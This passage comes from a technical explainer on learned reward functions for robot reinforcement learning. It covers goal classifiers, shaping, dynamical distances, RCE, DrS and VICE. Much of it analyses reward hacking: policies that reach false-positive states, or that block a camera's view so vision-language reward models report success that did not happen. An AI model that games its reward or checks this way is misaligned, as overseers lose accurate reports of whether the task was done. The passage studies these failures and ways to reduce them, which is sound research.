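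In the corridor, a designer could keep a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and use the smooth classifier's log p as the potential. Without discounting, the ten steps down the left arm then add −8.2 to the total reward, and the rest of the route adds +10.2. Standing still in the left arm adds nothing. Setting off still lowers the robot's reward at first, so learning may be slow, but waiting at the start is no longer the best policy. Adding log p itself at every step does not have this guarantee.

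The ideal potential is V*(s), the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. In a task without randomness, the shaped reward r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the robot could choose correctly by comparing immediate rewards. Knowing V* requires solving the task first, but even a rough estimate of how far away success is could help.

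Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy for the proxy reward, not for the true one. If the best policy under a goal classifier is to visit a false positive, it is still the best policy after shaping.

### Measuring distance in steps

A robot can learn from its own experience how far apart two states are. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) defines the *dynamical distance* from one state to another as the expected number of steps the current policy takes between them, given that it visits both in the same attempt. For a policy that follows the U-shaped corridor, the dynamical distance from start to goal is 22, although the straight-line distance is 2.

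To learn this distance, the algorithm picks a state sᵢ and a later state sⱼ from a recorded attempt. It then trains a network d to predict the number of steps between them by minimising

L = ½ E[(d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))²].

Training on pairs of states from the same attempt requires no human labels or successful attempts. An attempt with 100 states contains almost 5,000 pairs, so there is plenty of training data even when the robot never completes the task.

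The dynamical distance can hide risk because it only counts cases where the policy visits both states. Suppose one route sometimes reaches the goal in two steps but usually ends in an irreversible failure, while another always reaches it in three. The distance along the risky route is 2 however rarely it succeeds, because the calculation leaves out the failures, so a robot that always minimised the distance would choose that route.

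Hartikainen and colleagues therefore use the negative distance as a reward and train the policy to maximise its sum over the whole attempt. This discourages risky actions that can leave the robot far from the goal for a long time. They also tested direct minimisation on a simulated valve-turning task, where it failed to learn. The simulation had no randomness, so risk doesn't explain the failure, which they say they do not fully understand.

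A real robotic hand with nine controllable joints learned from 32-by-32-pixel images to turn a valve by 180 degrees. Every 10,000 steps, a person looked at the final states of several recent attempts and picked the one closest to the desired result, which became the new goal. The hand learned the task in eight hours with ten such choices, all made in the first four. It performed similarly to a policy trained with a hand-designed shaped reward and to VICE with 20 goal images.

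Choosing goals this way also shortens the search, because each goal is a state the robot has already reached. Random exploration around it can produce a slightly better state for the person to choose next.

In the simulated valve task, Hartikainen and colleagues also tested a sparse reward of −1 per step until the robot reached the goal. Policies trained with this reward learned the task from a short list of measurements but failed to learn it from images, while policies trained with dynamical distances learned it from either input. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the sparse-reward method used goals described by three numbers when learning from measurements, while the distance method always compared full states.

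A learned distance is reliable only for states like those in its training data. A photograph of a finished task may show a state that the robot has never reached, so the predicted distance to it can be wrong. The method also needs attempts by the current policy, which slows data collection. Like a goal image, a distance to one goal state would specify one particular slot on the bookshelf.

Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, reduce the data problem by training the distance inside a learned model of the environment, where the current policy can make new attempts without moving the real robot. They studied tasks in which nobody returns the robot to its starting position between attempts. Their two model-based agents outperformed earlier methods on seven of eight tasks, without demonstrations or a reward from the environment. Both agents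 used learned distances, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the distances from that of the model and its exploration strategy.

Robometer's progress estimates can also guide the robot before its first success, but the estimated progress may not be real, as the wrong-object errors in *CriticHack* show.

### Classifying future success

A goal classifier labels the last state before success as 0. An alternative is to train a classifier to predict whether success will follow. This approach builds on *C-Learning* by Eysenbach and colleagues, which trains a classifier to distinguish later states in the same attempt from random states. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later states are about 100 steps ahead on average. Every attempt contains later states, so even one that never reaches the intended goal supplies positive examples.

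*Replacing Rewards with Examples* applies this idea to a collection of success examples. Its method, *recursive classification of examples* (RCE), trains a classifier C(s, a) whose odds are an estimate of future success:

w(s, a) = C(s, a) / (1 − C(s, a)).

Here w is the probability of success at a future time, with later times counting for less. For the best possible classifier, it satisfies

w(s, a) = (1 − γ) p(e = 1 | s) + γ E[w(s′, a′)].

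The first term covers success in the current state. The second passes the chance of success from the next state s′, where the policy takes action a′, back to the current state. This is a *Bellman equation*, the standard relation in reinforcement learning between the value of a state and the value of the states that follow it.

The algorithm can't calculate p(e = 1 | s) directly, so it uses the success examples in its place. They receive the label 1 and the weight 1 − γ. Each recorded move from s to s′ receives the label

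y = γw′ / (1 + γw′)

and the weight 1 + γw′, where w′ is the current estimate for the next state and action. If w′ is 1 and γ is 0.99, the label is about 0.50. A state one step before the goal therefore has a label well above zero. Once the estimate for that state has risen, the label for the state before it rises too, and so on back to the start.

The next table compares the possible signals in the U-shaped corridor for a robot that follows the correct route, stays at the goal afterwards, and has learned the exact value of w.

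| Position | Steps to the goal | Perfect goal classifier, p | Smooth classifier, log p | Future success, w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22 | 0 | −2.0 | 0.80 |
| Bottom of the left arm | 12 | 0 | −10.2 | 0.89 |
| Bottom of the right arm | 10 | 0 | −10.0 | 0.90 |
| Halfway up the right arm | 5 | 0 | −5.0 | 0.95 |
| Goal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The estimate w rises all along the route, even where the smooth classifier's output falls. At the goal, w is 1 and the classifier's output C is 0.5, so C is no longer the probability that the current state is a success.

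RCE does not always remove the search problem. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* proves that when values are stored in a table with a separate entry for each state and action, RCE's expected updates are equivalent to ordinary value iteration with the reward (1 − γ)p(e = 1 | s). In the imaginary 20-step task, a high value at the goal can then spread backwards only after the robot has recorded a move into the goal, which still takes about 2.1 million steps of random exploration. A neural network may shorten the search by generalising from the success examples to similar states, but that again depends on how it interpolates.

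The experiments suggest that this generalisation can be very useful. They covered seven simulated manipulation tasks, each with 200 success examples and no demonstrations. RCE outperformed all the earlier methods tested, including VICE and methods with frozen rewards. It learned to pick objects from a bin and to hammer in a nail, while the others made no progress on these tasks.

In three other tasks, the policy learned from images. RCE learned to reach for an object whose size varied between attempts, so it could not succeed by reproducing one of the example images. It was also the only method to make progress on clearing an object off a table. But none of the methods did well on image versions of the harder manipulation tasks, and RCE's predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated.

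The paper attributes RCE's faster learning to estimating future success directly, without first building a separate reward model. One piece of evidence is that SQIL, which also has no separate reward model, was the strongest competitor on several tasks. SQIL is an imitation method that assigns a reward of 1 to the examples and 0 to everything else. It still learned more slowly than RCE, which the paper attributes to differences between the two algorithms.

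The standard version of RCE assumes that the person visited each state as often as the robot did. The paper also analyses a more cautious version that maximises success under the least favourable assumption about how often the person visited each state. This encourages the policy to reach many of the success examples, not just the easiest ones, so it can still succeed if some are mislabelled.

### Learning rewards from stages

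Many tasks have recognisable stages that can provide feedback before final success. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) gives the example of opening a cabinet door. The robot approaches the handle, grasps it and pulls the door, then releases the handle and keeps the door steady. Two yes-or-no tests are enough to tell the stages apart: whether the robot has grasped the handle, and whether the door is open far enough.

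Using the stage number k as the reward shortens the search, as the reward after every fifth step does in the 20-step task, but the reward is still constant within each stage. DrS makes the reward vary within a stage by training a separate classifier for each one. For stage k, the positive examples come from attempts that got past that stage, and the negative examples come from attempts that did not.

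The labels therefore apply to whole attempts. A state near the handle can be a positive example if the robot later grasped the handle, even though the door was still closed at that moment. States that are common in successful attempts and rare in failed ones get higher outputs. These outputs give information about progress that a goal classifier's labels leave out.

The reward for reaching state s′ in stage k is

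R(s′) = k + α tanh(fₖ(s′)),

where fₖ is the raw output of that stage's classifier. The function tanh keeps the classifier's contribution between −α and α. For any α below ½, every state in stage k + 1 has a higher reward than every state in stage k. Mu and colleagues use α = ⅓, so rewards in stage 1 lie between 0.67 and 1.33, and rewards in stage 2 lie between 1.67 and 2.33. A classifier error can mislead the robot within a stage but can't make an earlier stage look better than a later one.

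Mu and colleagues tested DrS on more than 1,000 variants of picking up and placing objects, opening cabinet doors and turning taps. They learned the reward on some objects and reused it to train new policies on others. These policies learned faster and performed better than policies trained with sparse rewards, and on some tasks they matched policies trained with hand-written rewards. The hand-written reward for the cabinet door took more than 100 lines of code, while DrS required two tests.

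These tests are easy to write in a simulator, where the exact position of the door is available. On a real robot, they may require touch sensors or a vision system, which brings back part of the work that goal classifiers were meant to avoid. A classifier for each stage could replace the tests, but each one would need its own examples and could produce false positives.

DrS also needs some attempts to progress beyond a stage before it has positive examples for that stage's classifier. Demonstrations can supply these examples but are optional. Without demonstrations, the robot has to get far enough using the stage rewards alone. Because the DrS reward is not potential-based, it can change which policy is best. If attempts end on success, the robot can collect more reward by waiting in a late stage than by finishing, since the reward is mostly positive. Making all attempts the same length removes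 this particular incentive.

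## Why reinforcement learning finds the classifier's errors

Once the reward differs between states, reinforcement learning begins to shift the policy towards the states where the classifier's output is highest. The designer wants those to be the states where the book is on the shelf, but if the output is also high in other states, the same learning rule can take the robot there.

Stanford CS 224R gives the argument in two lines: reinforcement learning heads for states that the classifier rates highly, and it may simply find some that were missing from the training data. Spelled out, the argument rests on three premises:

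- Training constrains the classifier's output only on its training support.
- The policy can leave the training support.
- Optimisation favours any state with a high output, whether or not the task is accomplished in it.

If all three conditions hold, learning leads the policy to false positives. It doesn't lead the policy to *false negatives*, states where the task is accomplished but the classifier rejects them. The reward there is low, so the policy moves away, and it can still succeed in another goal state that the classifier accepts. Singh and colleagues likewise attribute exploitation to false positives, because the policy seeks states where the classifier's output is high.

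### Where the premises fail

None of the premises holds without exception, which helps explain why some frozen classifiers work well.

Outside the support, the output is often right anyway. The first premise only says that nothing rules errors out. (Classifiers also make errors inside the support, when the examples fit more than one goal.)

The robot and the room determine whether the policy can reach states outside the training data. A hacker with access to the image file could change single pixels until the classifier accepted it, but a robot can only produce images that its camera records of real scenes its arm can bring about. An error in a state the robot can't reach does no harm, so Singh and colleagues are stricter than necessary when they write that exploitation "can only be avoided" if the negative examples cover the entire state space. In a simulated grid with 50 positions, a person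 could label every position, leaving no unseen state for the policy to find.

The premise about optimisation describes what the algorithm is meant to maximise, but a real algorithm may never reach the maximum. A training run of 25,000 steps visits at most 25,000 states, so it may miss every false positive. Even if the algorithm finds one, the false positive may give a lower return than the real goal. Suppose the reward is 1 for any accepted state, the real goal is 20 steps away and the nearest false positive is 50 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal is worth 0.82 and reaching the false positive 0.61, so the best policy under the proxy reward does the task properly.

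HIL-SERL, with its perfect success rate, may be a case of this kind. Luo and colleagues trained its classifiers offline, but their robots had a lot of help finding the real goal. Humans corrected the robots, half of each training batch came from stored human data, and each attempt started inside a predefined area. The classifiers probably had false positives, but these may have been harder to reach than the goal. This is an inference, because Luo and colleagues did not look for false positives.

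### How 99.9% accuracy can mean mostly false successes

Suppose a robot can reach a million distinct states, and the task is accomplished in 100 of them. A classifier accepts all 100 and wrongly accepts 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 states. About 91% of the states it accepts are therefore false positives, even though its accuracy over all reachable states is 99.9%. A classifier that rejected every state would be even more accurate, at 99.99%.

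| Share of non-goal states accepted | False states accepted | Share of accepted states that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 1% |

An ordinary evaluation set would hardly reveal this. If it holds 600 goal images and 600 random non-goal images, the classifier with the 0.1% error rate makes 0.6 mistakes on average and has a 55% chance of making none. About 99.9% of the images it accepts show the finished task. It looks so much better here because half of the evaluation images show the goal, compared with one in 10,000 of the reachable states. To be 95% confident that the false acceptance rate is below 0.01%, a designer would have to test about 30,000 random non-goal images without finding an error. That is 30 times HIL-SERL's usual number of negatives.

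Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, saw a gap like this in practice. They used vision-language models, which process both images and text, to judge whether a game-playing agent had carried out a written instruction. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, 98% of the test cases that one of these reward models accepted were correct (its precision). Yet agents trained with its reward scored 9.4, while agents trained by the same algorithm without any reward model scored 16.8. The exact test figures deserve some caution, because the paper reports an F1 score of 0.76. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, and the paper's values for those two measures would give 0.98.

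Where the policy ends up depends on how easy each accepted state is to find, as well as on how many there are. If the robot were equally likely to come across any accepted state, its first apparent success would be false 91% of the time. That figure would drop to 9% if demonstrations made each true goal state 100 times easier to find, or rise to 99.9% if each true goal state were 100 times harder to find.

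A longer search also tends to find larger errors. If the errors in the classifier's logits were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest among 100 states would average about 2.5 standard deviations, and the largest among a million about 4.9. Real errors aren't normally distributed, and they aren't independent either, because similar images tend to share them. Still, the policy's reward depends on the largest error it can find, which can be much larger than the typical error measured on an evaluation set.

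### How far a test error can be trusted

The evaluation set and the policy visit the same states with different frequencies, and a short derivation shows how much this matters. Let q(s) be the frequency of state s in the test data and d(s) the share of its time that the policy spends there. Let e(s) be the size of the reward error in s, which lies between 0 and 1 if the reward is the classifier's output. The test error is

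ε = Σ q(s) e(s).

The policy's own expected error uses d(s) in place of q(s). Multiplying and dividing by q(s) gives

Σ d(s) e(s) = Σ [d(s)/q(s)] q(s) e(s) ≤ C × ε,

where C is the largest value of d(s)/q(s) over all states. This is the *coverage bound*. It requires the test data to include every state that the policy visits; otherwise C is infinite.

In the example with a million states, suppose each state appears equally often in the test data, so that q(s) is one in a million, and ε is 0.001. If an untrained policy visits no state more than five times as often as it appears in the test data, C is at most 5 and the expected error is at most 0.005, so the test result is a good guide. A policy that settles in a single state has a C of about a million, which raises the bound to about 1,000. This bound gives no information, since the error can't exceed 1.

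The bound stops limiting the error at C = 1/ε, which is 1,000 in this example. A policy reaches this value by spending 0.1% of its time in one state. The bound is also tight, since a policy that divides its time equally among the 1,000 falsely accepted states has a C of 1,000 and an error of exactly 1.

Learning raises C because the robot spreads its time over many states early on and concentrates it on a few as the policy improves. The test error is therefore least informative about the finished policy, which is the one the designer wants to use.

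Including goal examples in the test data makes the bound informative for a policy that reaches the goal, but not for one that settles in a false positive. If half of the test data show the 100 true goal states, each of these states has a frequency of 0.005, and ε is 0.0005. A policy that settles in one of them has a C of 200, so its expected error is at most 0.1. For a policy that settles in a false positive, C is two million.

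### When a low test error guarantees a good policy

An error in the reward matters only if it leads to a worse policy. *Regret* measures this as the true reward lost by using the learned policy instead of the best one. Let J(π) be the average true reward per step under policy π, and Ĵ(π) the average proxy reward. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the proxy. By definition, Ĵ(π*) is no higher than Ĵ(π̂), which gives

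J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The bracket with π* is large only if the proxy reward is too low in the states the best policy visits, so false negatives elsewhere don't affect it. The bracket with π̂ is large if the proxy reward is too high in the states the learned policy visits, and learning moves the policy towards states with this error.

If every state has a frequency of at least q_min in the data, C can't exceed 1/q_min for any policy. The coverage bound then limits both brackets, so the regret is at most 2ε/q_min. Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), showing that a sufficiently low test error ensures low regret when the data cover everything.

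A "sufficiently low" test error can be extremely low. With a million equally frequent states, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.01 requires a test error below 0.000000005. A yes-or-no classifier that misclassifies a single state has an error of 0.000001, so this version of the guarantee applies only if the classifier makes no errors.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that for any fixed test error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which some reward function with that error has an optimal policy with high regret. In an example of their construction, a policy drops the book behind the shelf and on the way passes through 50 states that together make up 0.005% of the data. A classifier that wrongly accepts these states and is right about all others is 99.995% accurate. But the failing policy receives the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can do better under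 the proxy.

Collecting different data doesn't necessarily help. Suppose there are more than 1,000 ways to fail that share no states after the starting one. However the designer collects the data, at least one of these ways makes up less than 0.1% of it, because together they can't exceed 100%. A classifier can then accept every state along that way to failure and still have a test error below 0.1%.

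These statements show that a classifier can have a low test error even when the policy that maximizes its reward is useless, but not that training is likely to produce such a classifier. It would be an odd coincidence if a network wrongly accepted exactly the states along one failing route. Experiments are needed to measure how often real classifiers come close to this.

A designer can also limit how far the policy moves. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems persist under the usual penalties for departing from a starting policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) is more hopeful, on the condition that the penalty applies to how often the policy visits each state and not just to its choice of actions. It recommends the chi-squared divergence,

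χ² = Σ d(s)²/q(s) − 1,

where q(s) now stands for the state frequencies of a reference policy. If these match the data, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a relative of the coverage bound:

Σ d(s) e(s) ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(Σ q(s) e(s)²).

The chi-squared version averages the frequency ratios instead of taking the largest. For the earlier policy, which spends an extra 0.1% of its time in one rare state and otherwise matches the data, the coverage bound gives an error of about 1, which is useless, while the chi-squared version gives 0.045. For a policy that spends all its time in one state, the chi-squared version gives 32, which is also useless.

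In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, this kind of penalty reduced reward hacking better than the usual one in four settings. However, the policy has to stay near states that the reference policy already visits. If a robot's reference policy never shelves a book, the robot would incur an enormous penalty for learning to shelve one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adds that the method optimises against one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee for other proxies that correlate equally well with the true reward. Its own method trains the policy against the worst of these proxies.

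### Are false positives really worse?

Huang and colleagues tested the asymmetry using a simulated reward with access to the game's internal state, so they could choose which kind of error to add. One version removed a percentage of the rewards for completing true subgoals. The other gave a one-off reward of 0.1, a tenth of a true subgoal reward, in the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards lowered the agents' final scores more than the missing rewards did, even though each false reward was small and some were far from the correct route.

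Although the error percentages were equal, the second version contained many more errors, because a game has far more irrelevant states than subgoals. The experiment is therefore a poor measure of how harmful a single error is. But it fairly represents the problem a designer faces, because real classifiers also have many more opportunities for false positives than for false negatives.

Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem that treats the reward model as an estimate of the future reward from a state. If the estimate never exceeds the true value, the amount it can mislead the learning algorithm is limited. False negatives don't break this condition, but a single false positive can. The limit is then no longer guaranteed, though the proof doesn't show that performance must drop.

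In a more recent experiment, *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) deliberately allowed more false rejections in order to reduce false acceptances. They used a vision-language model as a success detector for simulated robot arms. Before reinforcement learning began, they rewrote the model's instructions but left the model unchanged. A second model proposed new wordings, and the algorithm kept those that scored better on a few demonstrations, with correct rejections counting 100 times as much as correct acceptances.

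For a task in which the arm has to pick up a can and put it in its place, the detector with the original instruction accepted every true success and 26.1% of the unfinished states. With the new instruction, it accepted none of the unfinished states but only 68.8% of the true successes. Policies trained with the new instruction still did better. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, their success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-defined success test.

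The false-positive rate of zero was measured on the same three demonstrations that the algorithm used to choose the wording. These demonstrations cover states on the way to success, so the rate is little evidence of how the classifier handles other states that a badly trained arm might reach. The policy results are better evidence because the policies did reach such states and still improved.

Because correct rejections counted for so much, the search sometimes settled on an instruction that rejected everything, and it rarely recovered. Gumbsch and colleagues had to repeat the search from several starting points. A reward based on such an instruction has no false positives for the robot to exploit, but it has no true positives either, so the robot learns nothing.

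### How sparse rewards lead to hacking

The two failures are connected: the rarer true success is, the more likely it is that the robot's first reward is a false one. Suppose an untrained robot completes the task in one attempt in a million, and in one attempt in a thousand it wanders into a state that the classifier wrongly accepts. The probability that its first reward comes from a false positive is

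0.001 / (0.001 + 0.000001) = 99.9%.

With a perfect classifier, this robot would learn nothing for about a million attempts. With the imperfect one, it receives a reward after about a thousand, but for reaching a false positive instead of the goal. The algorithm then makes the actions that led to the false positive more likely. Once the robot goes there in 90% of its attempts, only the remaining 10% can discover the real goal, so the chance of finding it drops to about one in ten million per attempt. The rewards the robot has received don't indicate that a better result exists.

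False positives often lie on the way to the goal, which makes them easier to reach than the goal. When Gumbsch and colleagues used the original instruction for a task in which an arm had to fit a nut onto a peg, the model often classified the task as complete while the arm was still picking up the nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but none of the policies ever completed the task.

Huang and colleagues saw something similar in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to fetch a key and leave the room. The reward model gave rewards across large areas of the screen, even for falling off cliffs. The agents repeated easy actions that brought rewards, such as moving in a certain direction, and neglected harder ones that need precise timing.

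If sparse rewards and false positives make each other worse, fixing only one should help little. The scores in this game fit that prediction. Agents with only the image-based reward model scored 0.142. Adding a bonus for seeing new things raised the score to 0.176, about what the bonus achieved without the reward model. Making the reward stricter instead, so that agents received it only once and only above a high threshold, raised the score from 0.142 to 0.162. Agents with both the bonus and the stricter reward scored 0.267.

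In Crafter, however, the learned reward lowered agents' scores even after the correction. Agents with both changes scored 11.0 with this reward model and 13.1 with another, while agents with only the bonus scored 19.7.

Demonstrations are usually described as a way to speed up learning, but they also make it more likely that the first reward comes from a real success.

### Telling a hacked reward from a weak one

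A robot that fails after training may have had a reward that was too weak to learn from, or one that it could raise without doing the task. The success rate is zero in both cases. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these causes by comparing two numbers for each task. *Perceived success* is the highest progress that the reward model reports during an attempt, averaged over attempts. *True success* is the highest true reward, averaged in the same way. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the reward gave the policy too little to learn from.

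SOLE-R1 is a vision-language model that takes a video of a robot and a written goal as input and compares them. At each time step it generates a short explanation of what has changed, then a progress score from −100 to 100, which becomes the reward after clipping and rescaling. Its training data include 1.2 million explanations from about 41,000 videos, many of which show failures. In simulation, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into expert attempts, and for real videos they played some segments backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its progress.

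SOLE-R1 was tested as a reward model on 40 manipulation tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. Each robot started with a random policy and received no true rewards, demonstrations or adjustments for the task, so all guidance came from the reward model. This is a much harder test than the one in HIL-SERL. With SOLE-R1, robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the reward model and 5 with Gemini. Specialised reward models, including Robometer and RoboReward, led to almost no success outside one simulator.

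The general-purpose models failed mainly through reward hacking, in which the policies found behaviour that earned high progress scores while true success stayed near zero. SOLE-R1's failures more often came from a weak reward. The model usually classified the task as unfinished correctly, but its scores were too flat or noisy to guide the robot's next action.

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 recorded attempts by hand and assigned each failure to its main cause:

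| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a brief event, such as first contact | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Unclear state of an object in the camera view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Mistaking closeness or alignment for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reporting success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

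With GPT-5 and the two Gemini models, the most common error was a false report of success. For example, when the gripper blocked the view of an object, the model sometimes reported that the arm had lifted it. A policy can learn to block the view in this way because doing so earns reward. Most of SOLE-R1's errors made the reward too low.

Retraining the model without parts of its data showed where this difference comes from. Without the written explanations, failures shifted towards weak rewards, with long stretches in which the score hardly changed. Without the attempts containing random actions, hacking increased substantially, even though the reversed videos were still in the data. Robots learned to hover near an object or line up with it, and the model scored this as progress. This agrees with the argument from training support. An untrained policy spends most of its time in clumsy, half-finished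 states, and a model trained only on expert attempts has no data on them.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Perceived success uses the highest score in an attempt, so one brief error can make a weak reward look like a hacked one. The real-robot results come from a single training run per task. The method also needs the true reward, which a simulator provides, but for a robot in a kitchen a person would have to judge a sample of attempts.

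## Correcting the classifier while the policy learns

A frozen classifier keeps making the same mistakes. If it wrongly accepts a book lying across the tops of the other books, it still does so after the robot has put the book there a thousand times. The robot's attempts could help correct this, because they show which states the policy has found. VICE (variational inverse control with events), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018 together with the ALL and ANY queries, uses these attempts as new training data.

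### VICE step by step

A person supplies goal examples but no negative examples. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts according to the current policy and records the states it passes through.
2. The algorithm labels all these states as negative, without anybody looking at them.
3. It trains the classifier to tell them from the goal examples.
4. It updates the policy with a reward from the new classifier, then returns to step 1.

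Let p_π(s) be the share of the policy's steps spent in state s. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, p_π takes the place of p_neg in the formula for the best possible classifier:

D(s) = p_pos(s) / (p_pos(s) + p_π(s)).

Before the robot first reaches the book-on-top state, p_π and p_pos are both zero there, so the classifier's output can be anything. Once the robot has been there, p_π is above zero while p_pos is still zero, so the correct output is 0. If the policy went there because the classifier's output was wrongly high, its visits supply the training data that corrects the error.

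The original version works with pairs of states and actions, and gives the classifier a special form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

Here f is the network that the algorithm trains, and π(a | s) is the probability with which the current policy chooses action a, which the algorithm already knows. The reward is the log-odds, and with this form they simplify to

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

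In theory, f approaches the log-probability of the event as training converges. The other term is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, so it keeps the robot trying different ones.

The original VICE takes its negative examples only from the policy's latest attempts. If the policy stops visiting a state that the classifier mistook for a goal, that state disappears from the training data, and the classifier may start making the same mistake again. Later versions keep old states as negatives, and the one on the Stanford CS 224R slides keeps every visited state.

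### Results in simulation

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a frozen classifier whose negatives came from random behaviour, and with a method that received the true reward, which was 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. They used three tasks. In Maze, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. In Ant, the four-legged robot has to crawl 3 metres. In Pusher, an arm pushes a cylinder to a target. Maze and Pusher used camera images.

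The table gives the final distance to the goal under the ALL query, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Goal examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE came closer to the goal than the frozen classifier on all three tasks. On Ant and Pusher it also beat the true reward, which is sparse, and Fu and colleagues attribute this advantage to a shaping effect. On Pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward based on the exact positions of the arm, the cylinder and the target.

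The retraining may cause some of this shaping. Early on, most negatives come from around the starting position, so the classifier learns to reject that area. States nearer the goal look more like the goal examples and appear less often among the negatives, so the classifier's output for them stays higher. As the policy moves toward the goal, the rejected area follows behind it. The experiment doesn't test this explanation separately.

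The evidence that VICE outperforms the true reward is much stronger on Pusher than on Ant. On Pusher, the spread between runs was 0.01 for VICE and 0.03 for the true reward. On Ant, the spread for the true reward was 1.35. With only five runs, that much variation makes the averages hard to compare. In the maze, the true reward did better, probably because random movement finds the goal often enough for the policy to learn from it.

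### Can the policy still hack the classifier?

According to the Stanford slides, the "classifier can't be exploited" once these negatives are added. *Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) more cautiously describes a VICE classifier as harder to exploit than a frozen one. The formula supports the slides' claim only for an ideal classifier, after retraining, and only in states that the robot has visited and that don't appear in the goal examples.

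Real systems fall short of this in two ways. First, the classifier is corrected only after the policy visits a state, so the policy can exploit a false positive until the next retraining and then find another. Each correction also spreads to similar states, so the policy may soon run out of false positives, but this isn't guaranteed. Second, a network has trouble giving very different outputs for nearly identical images. If the book stops a centimetre short of its final position, the image may resemble a goal example so closely that the output stays high, however often the robot produces that image. Smoothing the classifier, which helps with sparse rewards, makes this more likely.

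VICE also creates a labeling error that a frozen classifier doesn't have. When the robot shelves the book correctly, the algorithm labels that state as negative too. But according to the slides, the classifier's output for successful states stays at 0.5 or above if each batch has equal numbers of positives and negatives.

This is true if the classifier can't tell one success from another. All the goal examples then count as the same state, so p_pos is 1 for that state. Since p_π can't exceed 1, the output is at least 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, even if the policy spends every step in the goal. This bound requires equal numbers of positives and negatives. With ten negatives for every positive and a policy that spends half its steps in the goal, the output is 1/(1 + 5), or 0.17.

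On the bookshelf, the classifier can tell successes apart. Suppose half of the goal examples show the left slot and half the right, and the policy always uses the left one. Attempts are so long that the steps before success hardly count. Then

D(left) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3.

The robot succeeds every time, yet the classifier's output for its successful states is below 0.5, even with balanced batches. The next table shows when this happens.

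| Policy's steps in the left slot | Policy's steps in the right slot | D(left) | D(right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The classifier's output for a successful state falls below 0.5 when that state is more common in the policy's experience than among the goal examples. This only happens once the policy is already good, so the error does little harm early in training.

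### Matching the examples instead of succeeding

In the third row of the table, the reward for the left slot is log(0.5/1), or −0.69, while the reward for the right slot is very large. The policy therefore gets more reward by switching to the right slot, although it was already doing the task perfectly. Switching stops increasing the reward only when the policy uses both slots equally often, as in the goal examples.

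This holds in general. Averaging the log-odds reward over the policy's own steps gives

Σ p_π(s) log[ p_pos(s) / p_π(s) ] = −KL(p_π ‖ p_pos).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero only if they are identical. If half the photographs show each slot, a policy that always uses the left slot has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, and one that uses both slots equally has a divergence of 0, although both policies succeed every time. If two thirds of the photographs showed the left slot, the ideal policy under VICE would use it two thirds of the time.

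The robot can't match the goal examples exactly, because it starts each attempt away from the shelf and none of the examples show such states. Strictly, this makes the divergence infinite. But a real network's outputs are finite, so in practice the robot is rewarded for reaching the shelf quickly and then distributing its successes as the examples do. On a bookshelf with random starting positions, always choosing the nearer slot may produce roughly that distribution anyway.

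If a policy matched the examples perfectly, the classifier would output 0.5 for every goal state, so the reward would be the same in all of them. A cut-off of 0.85, like the one in *PAKT*, would then reject all the robot's successes. A VICE classifier is therefore a poor tool for checking whether the finished policy works or for deciding when to end an attempt.

Keeping old negatives weakens the effect. If the robot starts to succeed in the last third of training and then spends 20% of its steps in the left slot, the slot makes up only 6.7% of all stored states, and D(left) is 0.88.

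### Unstable training and too few examples

The policy and the classifier can also oscillate. If the policy in the example moves entirely to the right slot instead of dividing its time, D(right) drops to 1/3, D(left) rises to 1, and the next update moves the policy back to the left. Generative adversarial networks have the same kind of instability, and the Stanford slides list it as a weakness of this method. Each retraining of the classifier also changes the rewards, so some of the policy's estimates of future returns become outdated.

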